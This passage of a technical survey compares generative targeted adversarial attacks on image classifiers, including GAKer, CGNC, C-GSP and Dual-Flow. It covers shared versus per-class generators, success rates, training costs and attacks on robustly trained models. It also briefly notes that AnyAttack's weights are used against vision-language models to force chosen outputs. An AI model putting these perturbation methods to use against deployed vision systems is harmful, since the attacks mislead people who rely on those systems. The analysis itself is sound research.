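This is a cross-entropy loss whose alternatives come from the batch instead of a fixed set of classes. Each target picture has to be closer to its own altered photograph than to the other n − 1. Unlike GAKer's loss, this one penalises confusion with other targets. The temperature τ starts high and falls during training, which puts increasing weight on the alternatives that are hardest to tell apart. To make each perturbation work on many photographs, Zhang and colleagues copy the batch several times and shuffle the photographs in each copy.

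AnyAttack's decoder generates a perturbation without receiving the photograph under attack, so an attacker can compute the perturbation for a target once and add it to any number of photographs. However, the attacker can't adapt it to each photograph's content. GAKer and CD-MTA compute a new perturbation for every pair of photograph and target image.

After pretraining, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the decoder for a particular task, with or without extra networks in the loss. On COCO they tested retrieval, in which a model matches pictures to captions, and measured how often the attacker's intended match appeared among the top results. Averaged over several cut-offs, AnyAttack scored 26.2% on a CLIP model it had not trained against without the extra networks, and 35.9% with them. The best single-image attack scored 20.9%. On judging whether a sentence agrees with a picture, AnyAttack scored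 17.5% without the extra networks and 44.8% with them, compared with 24.8% for the best single-image attack. The single-image attacks had no extra networks, so the fairer comparison is with AnyAttack's lower figures, which are better than the best single-image attack on retrieval but worse on the second task.

An example image is a poor way to specify exact words. *VisInject* (2026), which uses AnyAttack's public weights to attack vision-language models, notes that AnyAttack can take any image as its target but has no built-in way to encode a chosen phrase. An attacker who wants the model to output a certain sentence must first find or make a target image that leads the model to produce it.

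### When the picture is not part of the condition

An attack that uses a target image can't always switch to a new one after training. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses a "threat image" to set the features that a publicly available encoder should extract from the altered photographs. The generator receives only the clean photograph. The threat image is used in the loss, as the class index was in the first per-class generators, so a new threat image would presumably require retraining.

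AIM does give its generator both a photograph and a guide image, through a module that can be added to an ordinary attack generator. But its targeted training also aims at a target label, so the guide image isn't the only source of information about the target. The differences between the five methods are:

| Method | What the generator receives | Role of classes in training the generator |
|---|---|---|
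| GAKer | Photograph and target picture's feature vector | Select the target pictures |
| CD-MTA | Photograph and target picture | Select and pair the pictures |
| AnyAttack (pretraining) | Target picture's CLIP vector | None |
| *AIM*, targeted version | Photograph and guide image | Set the target in the loss |
| *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* | Photograph | None; one threat image sets the target |

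### When one picture represents its class badly

Unlike a class name, which covers every teapot, an example image shows only one, which may be half hidden behind a vase. A generator that copies the image's features will also copy the vase's, and the victim model may classify the adversarial image as "vase".

Sun and colleagues answer that the attacker can choose a good picture. To imitate a person picking clear, unobstructed pictures, they took ten images with low classification loss for each unseen class from ImageNet's validation set and drew the target at random from those ten. This setup favors the attacker, because the pictures were ranked by a classifier trained on the class, and the ones a person finds clear may not be the ones with low loss.

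The choice of pictures also affects the comparison between known and unseen classes. For each known class, Sun and colleagues used the training image with the lowest loss, while for each unseen class they picked one at random from the ten best of 50. The known classes therefore had better target pictures, which the generator had probably also seen in training. This may explain some of the difference in success.

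Gonçalves and colleagues argue that a single picture is enough to describe the target and that an attacker will normally have one. Someone who wants to impersonate a particular person to a face recognition system knows who that person is and can find a photograph. To be useful, the system has to recognise that person in any reasonable photograph, so the attacker's photograph doesn't need to come from the training data.

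The argument shows that the victim should recognise the target picture. For the attack to work, the victim must recognise a faint copy of some of the picture's features on top of another image, which is much harder. A picture that is easy to classify may still be hard to copy within the perturbation budget. If the surrogate was trained on the target class, the attacker can try several pictures and keep the one that works best on the surrogate. The attacker can't use the surrogate's labels for this check when the class was missing from its training.

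Another remedy would be to describe the class with several pictures. GAKer's condition is a vector, so an attacker could average the vectors of ten teapots, which should reduce the vase's influence and keep what the teapots share. Sun and colleagues don't report trying this. Averaging would suit CD-MTA less well, because combining maps of teapots in different positions would blur the layout that CD-MTA is designed to copy.

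## How much transfer is lost against one generator per class

A per-class generator can devote all its weights to one target, while a conditional generator has to use the same weights for viaducts, teapots and every other class it serves. On the surrogate, sharing can only hurt if both kinds of network train until they stop improving. Let L_c(θ) be the average surrogate loss toward class c for a network with weights θ and the condition set to c. For K classes,

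$$\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}L_c(\theta)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\min_{\theta}L_c(\theta)$$

The left side is the best average loss for one shared network, and the right side is the best for K separate networks of the same design. Suppose the weights have only two possible settings. The first gives a loss of 0.3 toward "viaduct" and 0.5 toward "teapot", and the second gives 0.5 and 0.2. A shared network has to use the same setting for both classes, so its best average is 0.35. Two separate networks can use a different setting for each class and average 0.25.

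The inequality applies to the surrogate's loss after unlimited training, so it doesn't determine the success rate on a victim model after a few days of training on a graphics card. Classes may share features that a single network needs to learn only once, and a network that fits the surrogate less closely may transfer better. The measured differences on the surrogate itself are small. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and eight target classes, C-GSP's single network has a white-box success rate of 93.4%, and eight CD-AP networks average 94.2%.

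### Eight classes, different methods

Most published comparisons set a new shared generator against older per-class ones. The table gives average success over six victim models on the eight-class test, for the two usual surrogates:

| Generator | Networks | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 8 | 36.16% | 35.14% |
| CD-AP | 8 | 45.07% | 40.70% |
| TTP | 8 | 31.14% | 60.13% |
| DGTA-PI | 8 | 52.77% | 65.42% |
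| C-GSP | 1 | 51.08% | 47.03% |
| CGNC | 1 | 52.80% | 58.40% |
| 2D-TGAF | 1 | 68.91% | 64.28% |
| Dual-Flow | 1 | 73.96% | 70.76% |

Dual-Flow's single network beats every set of eight per-class generators in the table, but none of those generators is built on a diffusion model. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much transfer Dual-Flow loses by using one network for all eight classes.

C-GSP beats CD-AP by about 6 points with either surrogate and leads on all twelve pairs of surrogate and victim. Fang and colleagues report much lower C-GSP scores on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, but without those two victims, C-GSP still leads by 5.1 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 7.9 with ResNet-152.

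But C-GSP and CD-AP differ in more than the number of classes per network. C-GSP limits its perturbation with tanh, while CD-AP clips. C-GSP also smooths the perturbation with a Gaussian filter during training, so the generator learns patterns that survive it. CD-AP can apply such a filter only after training, which cuts its average with Inception-v3 from 45.1% to 22.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute C-GSP's lead mainly to these two differences. They tried both changes in CD-AP's per-class framework, but their eight-class results don't include eight per-class generators with tanh and smoothing during training, which would have been the right comparison for C-GSP.

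Yang and colleagues also trained a version of C-GSP toward "sea lion" alone. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, it succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a method that adds one fixed perturbation to every image. This test used a budget of 10 and training images from COCO, and they give no score for the shared network under the same conditions.

The results in such tables depend heavily on who ran the baseline. TTP's 31.1% with Inception-v3 comes from the CGNC and Dual-Flow papers, but TTP averaged 46.0% when Yang and colleagues ran it with the same surrogate. They print that result beside the C-GSP scores from their eight-class test, so the target classes were probably the same. The two TTP figures are 15 points apart, more than twice C-GSP's lead over CD-AP.

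### DGTA-PI, the strongest per-class baseline

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection*, went in the opposite direction from sharing. They argue that even a generator for one class is too general if it applies the same weights to every photograph. Their generator, DGTA-PI, therefore adjusts its convolutions to the photograph it receives:

$$X_l=\mathrm{conv}\Big(X_{l-1};\ W+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n W_n\Big)$$

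X_l is the feature map after layer l. The kernel W and the N extra kernels W_n are fixed after training, while an attention module computes the mixing weights α_n from the photograph's features.

The other new component gives the network information about the target's appearance. Feng and colleagues reason that classifiers learn to associate a label with textures and styles as well as with the object itself, so an attacker can exploit the association by adding the target's texture. During training, DGTA-PI extracts a scale γ_t and a shift β_t from real photographs of the target class and applies them to the photograph's features X, after normalising these to mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

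$$\mathrm{AdaCN}(X)=\gamma_t\,\frac{X-\mu(X)}{\sigma(X)}+\beta_t$$

DGTA-PI keeps running averages of γ_t and β_t and uses them for the attack, so the attacker needs no target photograph at that stage. As in TTP, the loss matches the surrogate's outputs for altered images to its outputs for target photographs. In principle, training DGTA-PI on many classes and swapping in a different γ_t and β_t for each would make it a conditional generator. CD-MTA does something similar with a target picture.

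With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DGTA-PI and CGNC are nearly tied on average, at 52.77% and 52.80%. CGNC leads by 15.6 points on DenseNet, but DGTA-PI leads by an average of 3.1 points on the other victims. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, DGTA-PI does better on all six victims, by 1 to 13 points and by 7.0 on average.

Sharing may not cause that deficit, because DGTA-PI had more information to work with. DGTA-PI and TTP both train on photographs of the target class, while CGNC receives only the class's name. Fang and colleagues count this as an advantage of CGNC, since an attacker can train it on a collection that contains no pictures of the target.

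### GAKer and TTP on the same ten classes

Sun and colleagues tested sharing on a larger scale. They picked ten of GAKer's 200 known classes at random and trained a TTP generator for each. They then attacked toward those ten classes with both methods, using the GAKer network that had learned all 200. Their published averages cover eight models, including the surrogate. The black-box columns below leave the surrogate out:

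| Surrogate | TTP, all 8 models | GAKer, all 8 models | TTP, black-box | GAKer, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.51% | 65.41% | 52.9% | 60.7% |
| VGG-19 | 36.98% | 25.51% | 28.2% | 15.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.85% | 59.45% | 60.1% | 54.6% |

Averaged over the three surrogates, GAKer's black-box success rate is 3.4 points below TTP's, but it is higher with ResNet-50 and lower with the other two. This suggests that the difference depends more on how well each method suits the surrogate than on sharing one network among classes, since a loss caused mainly by sharing should appear with every surrogate. With VGG-19, GAKer succeeds on 93.8% of white-box attacks, so the shared network learned its targets, but the patterns it learned don't carry over to other models.

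Sun and colleagues report that ten TTP generators take 131 hours to train and GAKer takes 132, so the comparison is nearly equal in total computing time. With that much time, an attacker who wants only those ten classes would do better with TTP in two cases out of three, while GAKer would also cover 190 other classes. But the two methods use different networks and losses, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of sharing one generator across classes.

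It matters that both methods attacked the same ten classes, because some classes are harder to target. GAKer's average over all 200 known classes is 6.7 points lower than over these ten with ResNet-50, and 8.8 points lower with DenseNet-121. Success also varies between sets of classes when no network is shared. Naseer and colleagues trained a separate generator against ResNet-50 for each class in a set of ten and a set of 100. Average success over the same four victims fell from 79.7% on the ten to 74.3% on the 100 for TTP, and from 69.4% to 55.7% for CD-AP. A shared generator might therefore do 5 or even 14 points worse on one set of classes than on another even if sharing did no harm.

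### Masked fine-tuning

Comparing shared and single-class generators within one method avoids differences in architecture and loss. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned their shared generator, CGNC, separately for each of eight classes. Each time, they started from the same trained network, fixed the text input to one class, such as "a photo of a sea lion", and trained for five more passes over ImageNet.

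Plain fine-tuning of this kind lowered the success rate for some classes. Fang and colleagues attribute this partly to the generator concentrating its perturbation in a few regions of the image. They therefore hide random square patches of the perturbation at each training step:

$$x' = x + M\odot\delta$$

M is a grid the size of the image, with 0 in the hidden patches and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. A mask ratio of 0.2 removes about a fifth of the perturbation. Like 2D-TGAF's mask, M forces the generator to spread the target's features over the image. Attacks use the full, unmasked perturbation.

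The results by class, averaged over the six victims with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, were:

| Target class | Shared CGNC | Plain fine-tuning | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion | 64.3% | 70.2% | 81.6% |
| Barometer | 46.2% | 61.7% | 72.2% |
| Swing | 47.8% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| Pickelhaube | 38.8% | 48.3% | 52.4% |
| Fig | 60.3% | 64.4% | 77.5% |
| Combination lock | 52.7% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
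| Hand-held computer | 51.1% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| Rock python | 61.6% | 56.0% | 72.2% |
| Average | 52.8% | 60.5% | 70.0% |

"Swing" gains 34 points, while "hand-held computer" is 2 points lower than in the shared network. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, masked fine-tuning improves all eight classes and raises the average from 58.40% to 68.84%.

The fine-tuned networks also beat DGTA-PI on average with both surrogates. With ResNet-152 the lead is 3.4 points, about three-quarters of which comes from one victim, Inception-v4. With Inception-v3 the lead is 17.2 points. Fang and colleagues report this lead as a black-box average of 15.36 points, but that figure is correct only if the white-box scores are included.

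*Dual-Flow* applies the same masking to its own network and gains much less. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average rises from 73.96% to 76.79%. With ResNet-152, the paper prints a rise from 70.76% to 76.12%, but the second figure includes the surrogate. The six black-box scores add up to 439.21 and the white-box score is 93.65:

$$\frac{439.21}{6}=73.20\qquad\qquad \frac{439.21+93.65}{7}=76.12$$

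The shared network's 70.76% is an average over the six victims only, so the gain is 2.4 points and not 5.4.

### Why fine-tuning doesn't measure the cost of sharing

Fine-tuning CGNC changes the number of classes, the amount of training and the masking all at once, so the resulting gains of 17.2 and 10.4 points don't measure only the transfer lost by serving eight classes with one network.

The mask accounts for more than half of the gain:

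| Surrogate | Gain from plain fine-tuning | Further gain from the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 7.7 points | 9.5 points |
| ResNet-152 | 4.0 points | 6.5 points |

A mask can also be used when training one generator for many target classes. Liu and colleagues use one throughout 2D-TGAF's shared training, and it improves transfer there too. If Fang and colleagues had trained the shared CGNC network with a mask, it would probably have started from a higher score.

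The remaining 4.0 to 7.7 points still include the effect of extra training. The shared network is trained for ten passes over about 1.2 million photographs, divided among eight targets, so each target gets about 1.5 million training examples. Fine-tuning on a single target adds 6 million, which raises its total to about 7.5 million, five times as many. Dual-Flow is fine-tuned for 10,000 steps with batches of 4, which adds 40,000 photographs to the roughly 50,000 each class received in shared training.

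Dual-Flow's smaller gain therefore has several possible explanations. Its network is far larger, so eight classes may compete little for its capacity. It also received much less extra training, at less than half the learning rate of its shared training, and had less room to improve.

Comparing against fine-tuned networks could also underestimate the benefits of sharing. Part of the specialised networks' lead over DGTA-PI may come from their earlier training on all eight classes, which a generator trained on one class from scratch would not have.

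White-box scores suggest that limited capacity isn't the main problem. Masked fine-tuning raises white-box success by only 2.8 points for CGNC and 1.3 for Dual-Flow, with either surrogate. If eight classes had been too many for CGNC's network, it should have had more trouble getting the surrogate to predict the target label. But a 96% success rate leaves little room for improvement, and two networks with the same white-box score can produce patterns of very different quality.

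### A test that would separate sharing from training

The missing control would train the same architecture with the same loss, mask, surrogate and photographs, and vary only the number of classes per network. The answer would depend on how the experimenter equalised the computing:

- Equal total computing gives one shared network T training steps and each of K per-class networks T/K steps. Every class then has the same number of training examples in both arrangements. This comparison matters most to an attacker with a fixed budget.
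- Equal computing per network gives all of them T steps, so each class gets K times as many examples in the per-class arrangement. If the networks have stopped improving by then, the remaining gap is the lasting cost of sharing.

CGNC's published recipe could easily be adapted to the first of these. It fine-tunes the shared network eight separate times, for five passes each, which totals 40 passes over ImageNet. The experimenter would train the shared network for another 40 passes with the mask on, still drawing random targets, and compare it with the eight fine-tuned networks. Any difference would then be due to specialisation. Repeating both runs a few times would show whether a gap of 2 or 3 points, like Dual-Flow's, is more than chance.

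None of the ImageNet comparisons described so far between shared and per-class generators uses the same architecture and training compute for both. Han and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test comes closest, since both networks had the same design and trained for the same number of steps. The shared network transferred better, even though only part of its training was on the tested class. However, results on ten classes of small images are weak evidence about ImageNet.

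The evidence doesn't support a single figure for the loss. For eight classes, a loss of a few points seems more likely than the 10 to 17 points that CGNC gains from fine-tuning, because much of that gain comes from the mask and the additional training. The loss could also be zero.

### Training, storage and time per image

The main drawback of training one generator per class is the time it takes. Naseer and colleagues train each TTP generator for 20 passes over 50,000 photographs, with another 1,300 photographs of the target class as examples to match. They found that TTP after one pass transferred better than GAP and CD-AP after 20. That test used a single victim, a VGG-16 trained on stylised images, but it suggests that an attacker could train TTP for much less time and still have a usable generator.

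Fine-tuning CGNC for eight target classes takes fewer training passes than training eight separate generators, but it processes more photographs if those generators follow Naseer and colleagues' recipe. Fang and colleagues say that CGNC saves more than 100 passes, since eight generators at 20 passes each need 160, while CGNC needs 10 shared passes and five more for each class, or 50 in all. However, each pass in Naseer and colleagues' recipe covers only 50,000 photographs, so 160 passes come to 8 million. CGNC's 50 passes over the full ImageNet training set come to 60 million. Fine-tuning CGNC for one class processes six times as many photographs as training a TTP generator from scratch.

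The table sets these costs beside the eight-class scores. The count of training photographs includes repeats, and for the fine-tuned versions it includes each class's share of the shared training:

| Generator | Networks | Photographs per class | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 8 | 1 million | 31.1% | 60.1% |
| CGNC | 1 | 1.5 million | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| CGNC, fine-tuned | 8 | 7.5 million | 70.0% | 68.8% |
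| Dual-Flow | 1 | 50,000 | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| Dual-Flow, fine-tuned | 8 | 90,000 | 76.8% | 73.2% |

TTP's scores here may come from a different training setup, since Fang and colleagues describe earlier generative attacks as training on all of ImageNet. Dual-Flow's low counts understate its compute, because each photograph passes through a very large network many times and triggers six updates.

Storage is a minor concern by comparison. A TTP generator has 7.84 million parameters, or about 31 megabytes at four bytes each, so 1,000 of them would fit in 31 gigabytes. Dual-Flow's denoising network alone has about as many parameters as 110 TTP generators, so an attacker with eight targets would need less storage for eight TTP generators than for Dual-Flow. Fine-tuned versions of Dual-Flow add little, since each consists of LoRA weights on top of the same Stable Diffusion model.

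Sharing one generator across classes has almost no effect on the time per image. Yang and colleagues' figure of about 15 milliseconds applies to both C-GSP and CD-AP, because each attack makes one pass through a similar network. Dual-Flow takes much longer because it makes twelve passes through Stable Diffusion, but a per-class version would need the same twelve.

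## How success changes as one generator serves more classes

Training a separate generator for each of eight targets is still practical, so sharing one network matters most when there are hundreds. The eight-class test provides little evidence about how well sharing works at that scale. Its targets also look very different from one another (a sea lion, a barometer, a fig), whereas several hundred ImageNet classes will include many that look alike, such as breeds of dog.

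Yang and colleagues measured C-GSP's success against Inception-v3 and VGG-16 as they added target classes. Success declined only after they had added a moderate number of targets. Fang and colleagues compared C-GSP and CGNC in the same way on six victim models. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 200 target classes, CGNC's success was 14.71 points higher than C-GSP's. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, CGNC's success fell more gradually than C-GSP's.

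Fang and colleagues credit the text condition for this 14.71-point lead. But with the same surrogate, CGNC led by 17.88 points on eight classes, so its advantage in points didn't grow with the number of classes. They compared text with labels inside CGNC only on eight classes, so it is unknown how much of the 14.71 points comes from the text.

Too little training may also explain part of the decline in these curves. CGNC's ten training passes give each class about 1.5 million examples when there are eight targets, but 60,000 when there are 200. Fang and colleagues don't mention training longer for larger sets of classes, so longer training might reduce the decline.

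### Scores at 200 classes

Sun and colleagues trained C-GSP, ESMA and GAKer on the same 200 classes. Their published averages include the surrogate. The averages below leave it out and cover the seven other models, three of which (ViT, DeiT and CLIP) are built very differently from the surrogates:

| Surrogate | C-GSP | ESMA | GAKer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.6% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| VGG-19 | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.0% |
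| DenseNet-121 | 29.8% | 24.5% | 44.9% |

GAKer leads ESMA by 5.6 points on average across the three surrogates, but the whole lead comes from DenseNet-121. ESMA may have needed more training with that surrogate, since its white-box success was 81.5%, compared with above 95% for the other two. Gao and colleagues, who designed ESMA, had trained it for 350 passes instead of 300 when the surrogate was DenseNet-121 or VGG-19. Sun and colleagues list 20 passes for every surrogate, though over more photographs.

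Gao and colleagues tested C-GSP and ESMA on ten classes with the same three types of surrogate. Five victims appear in both papers for each surrogate, which allows a rough comparison between 10 and 200 classes:

| Generator | Surrogate | 10 classes | 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | ResNet-50 | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| C-GSP | VGG-19 | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| C-GSP | DenseNet-121 | 36.5% | 36.3% |
| ESMA | ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 63.2% |
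| ESMA | VGG-19 | 25.2% | 18.2% |
| ESMA | DenseNet-121 | 45.4% | 28.4% |

When the number of target classes rises from 10 to 200, C-GSP loses between 0.2 and 4.9 points, while ESMA gains 2 points with one surrogate and loses 17 with another. These uneven results suggest that adding classes doesn't always do serious harm. But the comparison probably understates the harm, because the ten-class generators trained on only 13,000 photographs and the 200-class generators trained on the ImageNet training set. The two groups may also have used different versions of some networks, such as VGG-19.

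### Limited capacity or interference

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for C-GSP's decline. One is that a single generator with a fixed number of weights can store only so many class patterns in detail. The much larger network in *Dual-Flow* does transfer better, but its pretraining may explain that, and its published tests cover only eight classes.

White-box results suggest that one generator has enough capacity for 200 classes, at least for fooling the surrogate. GAKer's white-box success on its 200 known classes is between 90.9% and 97.6%. C-GSP's is between 87.1% and 90.2%, about the same as the 84.3% and 88.7% that Fang and colleagues measured for it on eight classes with other surrogates. Han and colleagues' network exceeded 98% with all 1,000 classes, under a different limit on the perturbation. A lack of capacity could still make the patterns cruder, and a cruder pattern might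 fool the surrogate, which the generator trained against, but fail on a victim.

The other reason is interference between similar targets. Let L_a and L_b be the losses toward two targets, a and b, and let θ be the generator's weights. A small training step of size η on target a changes the loss toward b by approximately

$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_a\cdot\nabla_\theta L_b$$

Training on one target class also helps another if their gradients point in similar directions, but partly undoes the other's progress if the gradients point in opposing directions.

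Similar classes can help or hinder each other. "Tabby cat" and "tiger cat" both need fur and whiskers, so they may help each other early in training. Later, they can conflict. Suppose the target is "tabby cat" and the surrogate gives an altered photograph a probability of 0.50 for "tabby cat" and 0.45 for "tiger cat". Cross-entropy then pushes the tabby's logit up with a strength of 0.50 and the tiger cat's down with a strength of 0.45. When the next photograph's target is "tiger cat", the directions reverse. The generator therefore has to produce clearly different patterns for the two classes, and the details that separate two cats may vary more between classifiers than fur and whiskers do. "Tabby cat" and "viaduct" conflict little, because a cat pattern gives "viaduct" a probability near zero.

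Yang and colleagues found that a generator does worse with similar classes than with diverse ones. This is the most direct evidence for interference because the test varies which classes the generator serves, not just how many.

However, similar classes may be harder targets even when each has its own generator. A generator trained only toward "tabby cat" still has to keep the victim model from predicting "tiger cat", because both are among the victim's classes. Yang and colleagues don't report results from separate generators for the same similar and diverse classes, so we can't tell from their test how much of the difference comes from sharing one generator.

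ESMA's attacks transferred better when pre-training had spread the class embeddings out, which is some indirect evidence that targets can interfere with each other even when there are only ten. But the pre-trained embeddings also contain information from the surrogate about how the classes are related, so the extra distance may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### Splitting the classes with a determinantal point process

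Yang and colleagues address both problems by dividing the 1,000 classes among 20 generators, 50 to each, and grouping dissimilar classes together. The attack uses whichever generator covers the target class, so it still takes one pass.

They represent each class by its weights in the surrogate's last layer. Two classes with similar weight vectors tend to receive high scores for the same images. A radial basis function kernel, which decreases with the distance between two vectors, converts these weights into similarities:

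$$L_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i-d_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here d_i and d_j are the weight vectors of classes i and j, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity of a class with itself is 1.

A determinantal point process is a random way of choosing a subset that favours variety. The version that Yang and colleagues use, called a k-DPP, fixes the size of the subset at k and chooses each possible subset C with probability

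$$P(C)=\frac{\det(L_C)}{\sum_{|C'|=k}\det(L_{C'})}$$

L_C is the table of similarities among the classes in C. For two classes with similarity s, the determinant is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\ s&1\end{pmatrix}=1-s^2$$

If "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" have a similarity of 0.9, the determinant is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If "tabby cat" and "viaduct" have a similarity of 0.1, it is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The process is therefore about five times as likely to choose "tabby cat" and "viaduct" as the two cats. Two identical classes would have a determinant of 0, so the process would never choose them together.

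One pair of similar classes also lowers the determinant of a larger group. Three classes with pairwise similarities of 0.1 have a determinant of 0.972. If one similarity rises to 0.9, the determinant falls to 0.188.

There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 classes from 1,000, so the program can't calculate every determinant. It samples a group in two phases instead:

1. It computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the full similarity table and draws k eigenvectors at random, favouring those with large eigenvalues.
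2. It draws a class, with a probability that depends on how large that class's entries are in the chosen eigenvectors. It then replaces the eigenvectors with a set, smaller by one, in which that class's entries are all zero. This makes similar classes less likely to come next. The program repeats the step until it has k classes.

To divide up all 1,000 classes, the program repeats the procedure. If it removes each group before drawing the next, the last group is whatever classes remain, however similar they are. Earlier groups can't avoid similar classes either, because ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds, which is an average of about six per group when there are 20 groups.

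### All 1,000 classes

Yang and colleagues tested the 20 generators on the 1,000-class protocol, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Success ranged from 22.9% on GoogLeNet to 37.4% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and averaged 29.1% over six victim models. None of the seven iterative attacks they tested exceeded 4.7% on any victim. Inception-v3 is an unusually poor surrogate for iterative attacks, so the gap would probably be smaller with ResNet-50.

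Sharing a network among 50 classes instead of eight may not be the main reason for the 22-point drop from C-GSP's 51.1% average on the eight-class test. The success of iterative attacks fell too, although they optimise each image separately and have no shared network. The table compares C-GSP with Logit, DIM and two variants of DIM. TI-DIM smooths the gradients, and SI-DIM also computes them on scaled copies of the image.

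| Attack | 8 classes | 1,000 classes | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 51.1% | 29.1% | 57% |
| SI-DIM | 3.5% | 2.5% | 70% |
| Logit | 3.2% | 2.0% | 62% |
| DIM | 2.4% | 1.3% | 57% |
| TI-DIM | 2.7% | 1.5% | 55% |

The iterative attacks kept between 55% and 70% of their success, and C-GSP kept 57%. The usual eight classes therefore seem to be easier targets than the average ImageNet class, which could account for most of C-GSP's drop. The iterative attacks succeeded so rarely that their percentages are uncertain, and harder targets may not reduce success rates of 3% and 51% by the same proportion. Still, the drop from 51.1% to 29.1% does not measure how much sharing one generator among more classes reduces success.

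Fang and colleagues say that five CGNC generators with 200 classes each would do about as well on 1,000 classes as 20 C-GSP generators with 50 each, when Inception-v3 is the surrogate. If each generator trains for the same number of passes, using five instead of 20 would reduce total training by about three-quarters. Sun and colleagues measured 3.7 hours per pass for C-GSP on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, with 20 passes each, five generators would take 370 hours to train and 20 would take 1,480.

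The claim is plausible, given CGNC's lead at 200 classes with ResNet-152, but Fang and colleagues don't give 1,000-class scores for the five generators. A result on one group of 200 might not hold for the other four, because some classes are much harder to target than others. Each group of 200 would also contain 24 dog breeds on average, so interference could be worse than in groups of 50.

### Choosing which classes to train on

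GAKer's greedy method repeatedly adds the class with the lowest average similarity to those already chosen. It needed to pick only 200 classes and could leave the other 800 out of training. Sun and colleagues repeated the selection from several starting classes, so its 16.52-point gain over random selection, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, doesn't depend on one lucky starting class.

Because the greedy method minimises average similarity, it can pick a class that nearly duplicates one already chosen. Suppose it has chosen ten classes with no similarity to one another and has two candidates for the next place. Candidate A has a similarity of 0.9 to one of the ten and 0 to the rest, for an average of 0.09. Candidate B has a similarity of 0.1 to all ten, for an average of 0.10. The greedy method picks A. A determinantal point process would favour B, because adding A would multiply the determinant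 by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, while adding B would multiply it by 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.90. Sun and colleagues compare their method only with random selection, so it is unclear whether it works better in practice than a determinantal point process.

The scores at 200 classes also reflect the greedy choice, since C-GSP, ESMA and GAKer all trained on the selected set. GAKer's success from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 was 83.4%. Subtracting the 16.52 points gives about 67% for a random 200 classes. An attacker who needs particular targets can't choose the easy ones and should expect a success rate closer to 67%. Splitting all 1,000 classes into diverse groups avoids this problem because it includes every class.

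### How to tell capacity from interference

Adding classes increases the demand on the network's capacity and adds more pairs of similar targets, so a curve of success against the number of classes can't separate the two effects. To separate them, an experiment would have to vary network size and class similarity independently while keeping the number of classes fixed.

For example, an experimenter could train a small and a large generator on a set of 50 similar classes and on a set of 50 dissimilar ones. The large generator could have the same design with twice as many channels in every layer, which gives it roughly four times as many weights. If capacity is the main limit, the large generator should do clearly better on both sets. If interference is the main limit, the extra weights should help little on the dissimilar set, and both generators should do worse on the similar set. The gap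 between the two sets might also shrink in the larger network, which would mean that similar classes interfere mostly because they compete for the same weights.

Both sets should share a few target classes, and the experimenter should compare success only on those. For example, "tabby cat" could appear in one set with other animals and in the other with buildings and tools. Its difficulty as a target would then be the same in both sets, so lower success in the animal set would be due to the other classes in the network. Every class should also get the same number of training examples. Going from 50 classes to 200 would therefore require training four times as long, or the effect of too little training could again be mistaken for a lack of capacity.

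## Whether defended and differently built models resist

Most of the victims so far were ordinary classifiers with no defence. An owner can defend a classifier by training it to withstand altered images, or by cleaning each image before classifying it. A victim may also be built very differently from the surrogate, such as a vision transformer or a chatbot that accepts images.

### Six robustly trained networks

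Fang and colleagues attacked six networks with robust training, and *Dual-Flow* uses the same test. Two of the networks trained on adversarial examples. Three trained on stylised images, which are photographs repainted in the textures of artworks so that the network has to rely on shape. The sixth trained with AugMix, which blends randomly distorted copies of each photograph. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and eight target classes, the success rates were:

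| Victim | Training images | C-GSP | CGNC | Dual-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Adversarial examples | 14.60% | 22.21% | 44.50% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adversarial examples from several networks | 16.01% | 26.71% | 54.09% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised only | 16.84% | 29.83% | 59.35% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised and ordinary | 60.30% | 79.80% | 83.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised and ordinary, then fine-tuned | 65.51% | 84.05% | 84.28% |
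| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 42.88% | 63.75% | 76.35% |
| Average | | 36.02% | 51.06% | 66.94% |

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP averages 24.28%, CGNC 28.60% and Dual-Flow 62.78%. (The paper prints 62.28% for Dual-Flow, but its six scores average 62.78%.) Dual-Flow leads on every victim with both surrogates, though in one case by only 0.2 points. Its average also drops the least from ordinary to robust networks. With Inception-v3, it drops by 11 points, while CGNC's drops by 24.

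The averages combine two very different groups. The last three networks in the table offer little protection, and CGNC's success rate on each of them is higher than its 58.4% average on the six ordinary victims. All three are closely related to the surrogate, and their training data included ordinary photographs. The split is even clearer for GAP, which uses one generator per class and succeeds between 4.5% and 7.3% of the time on the first three networks and between 52% and 84% on the others.

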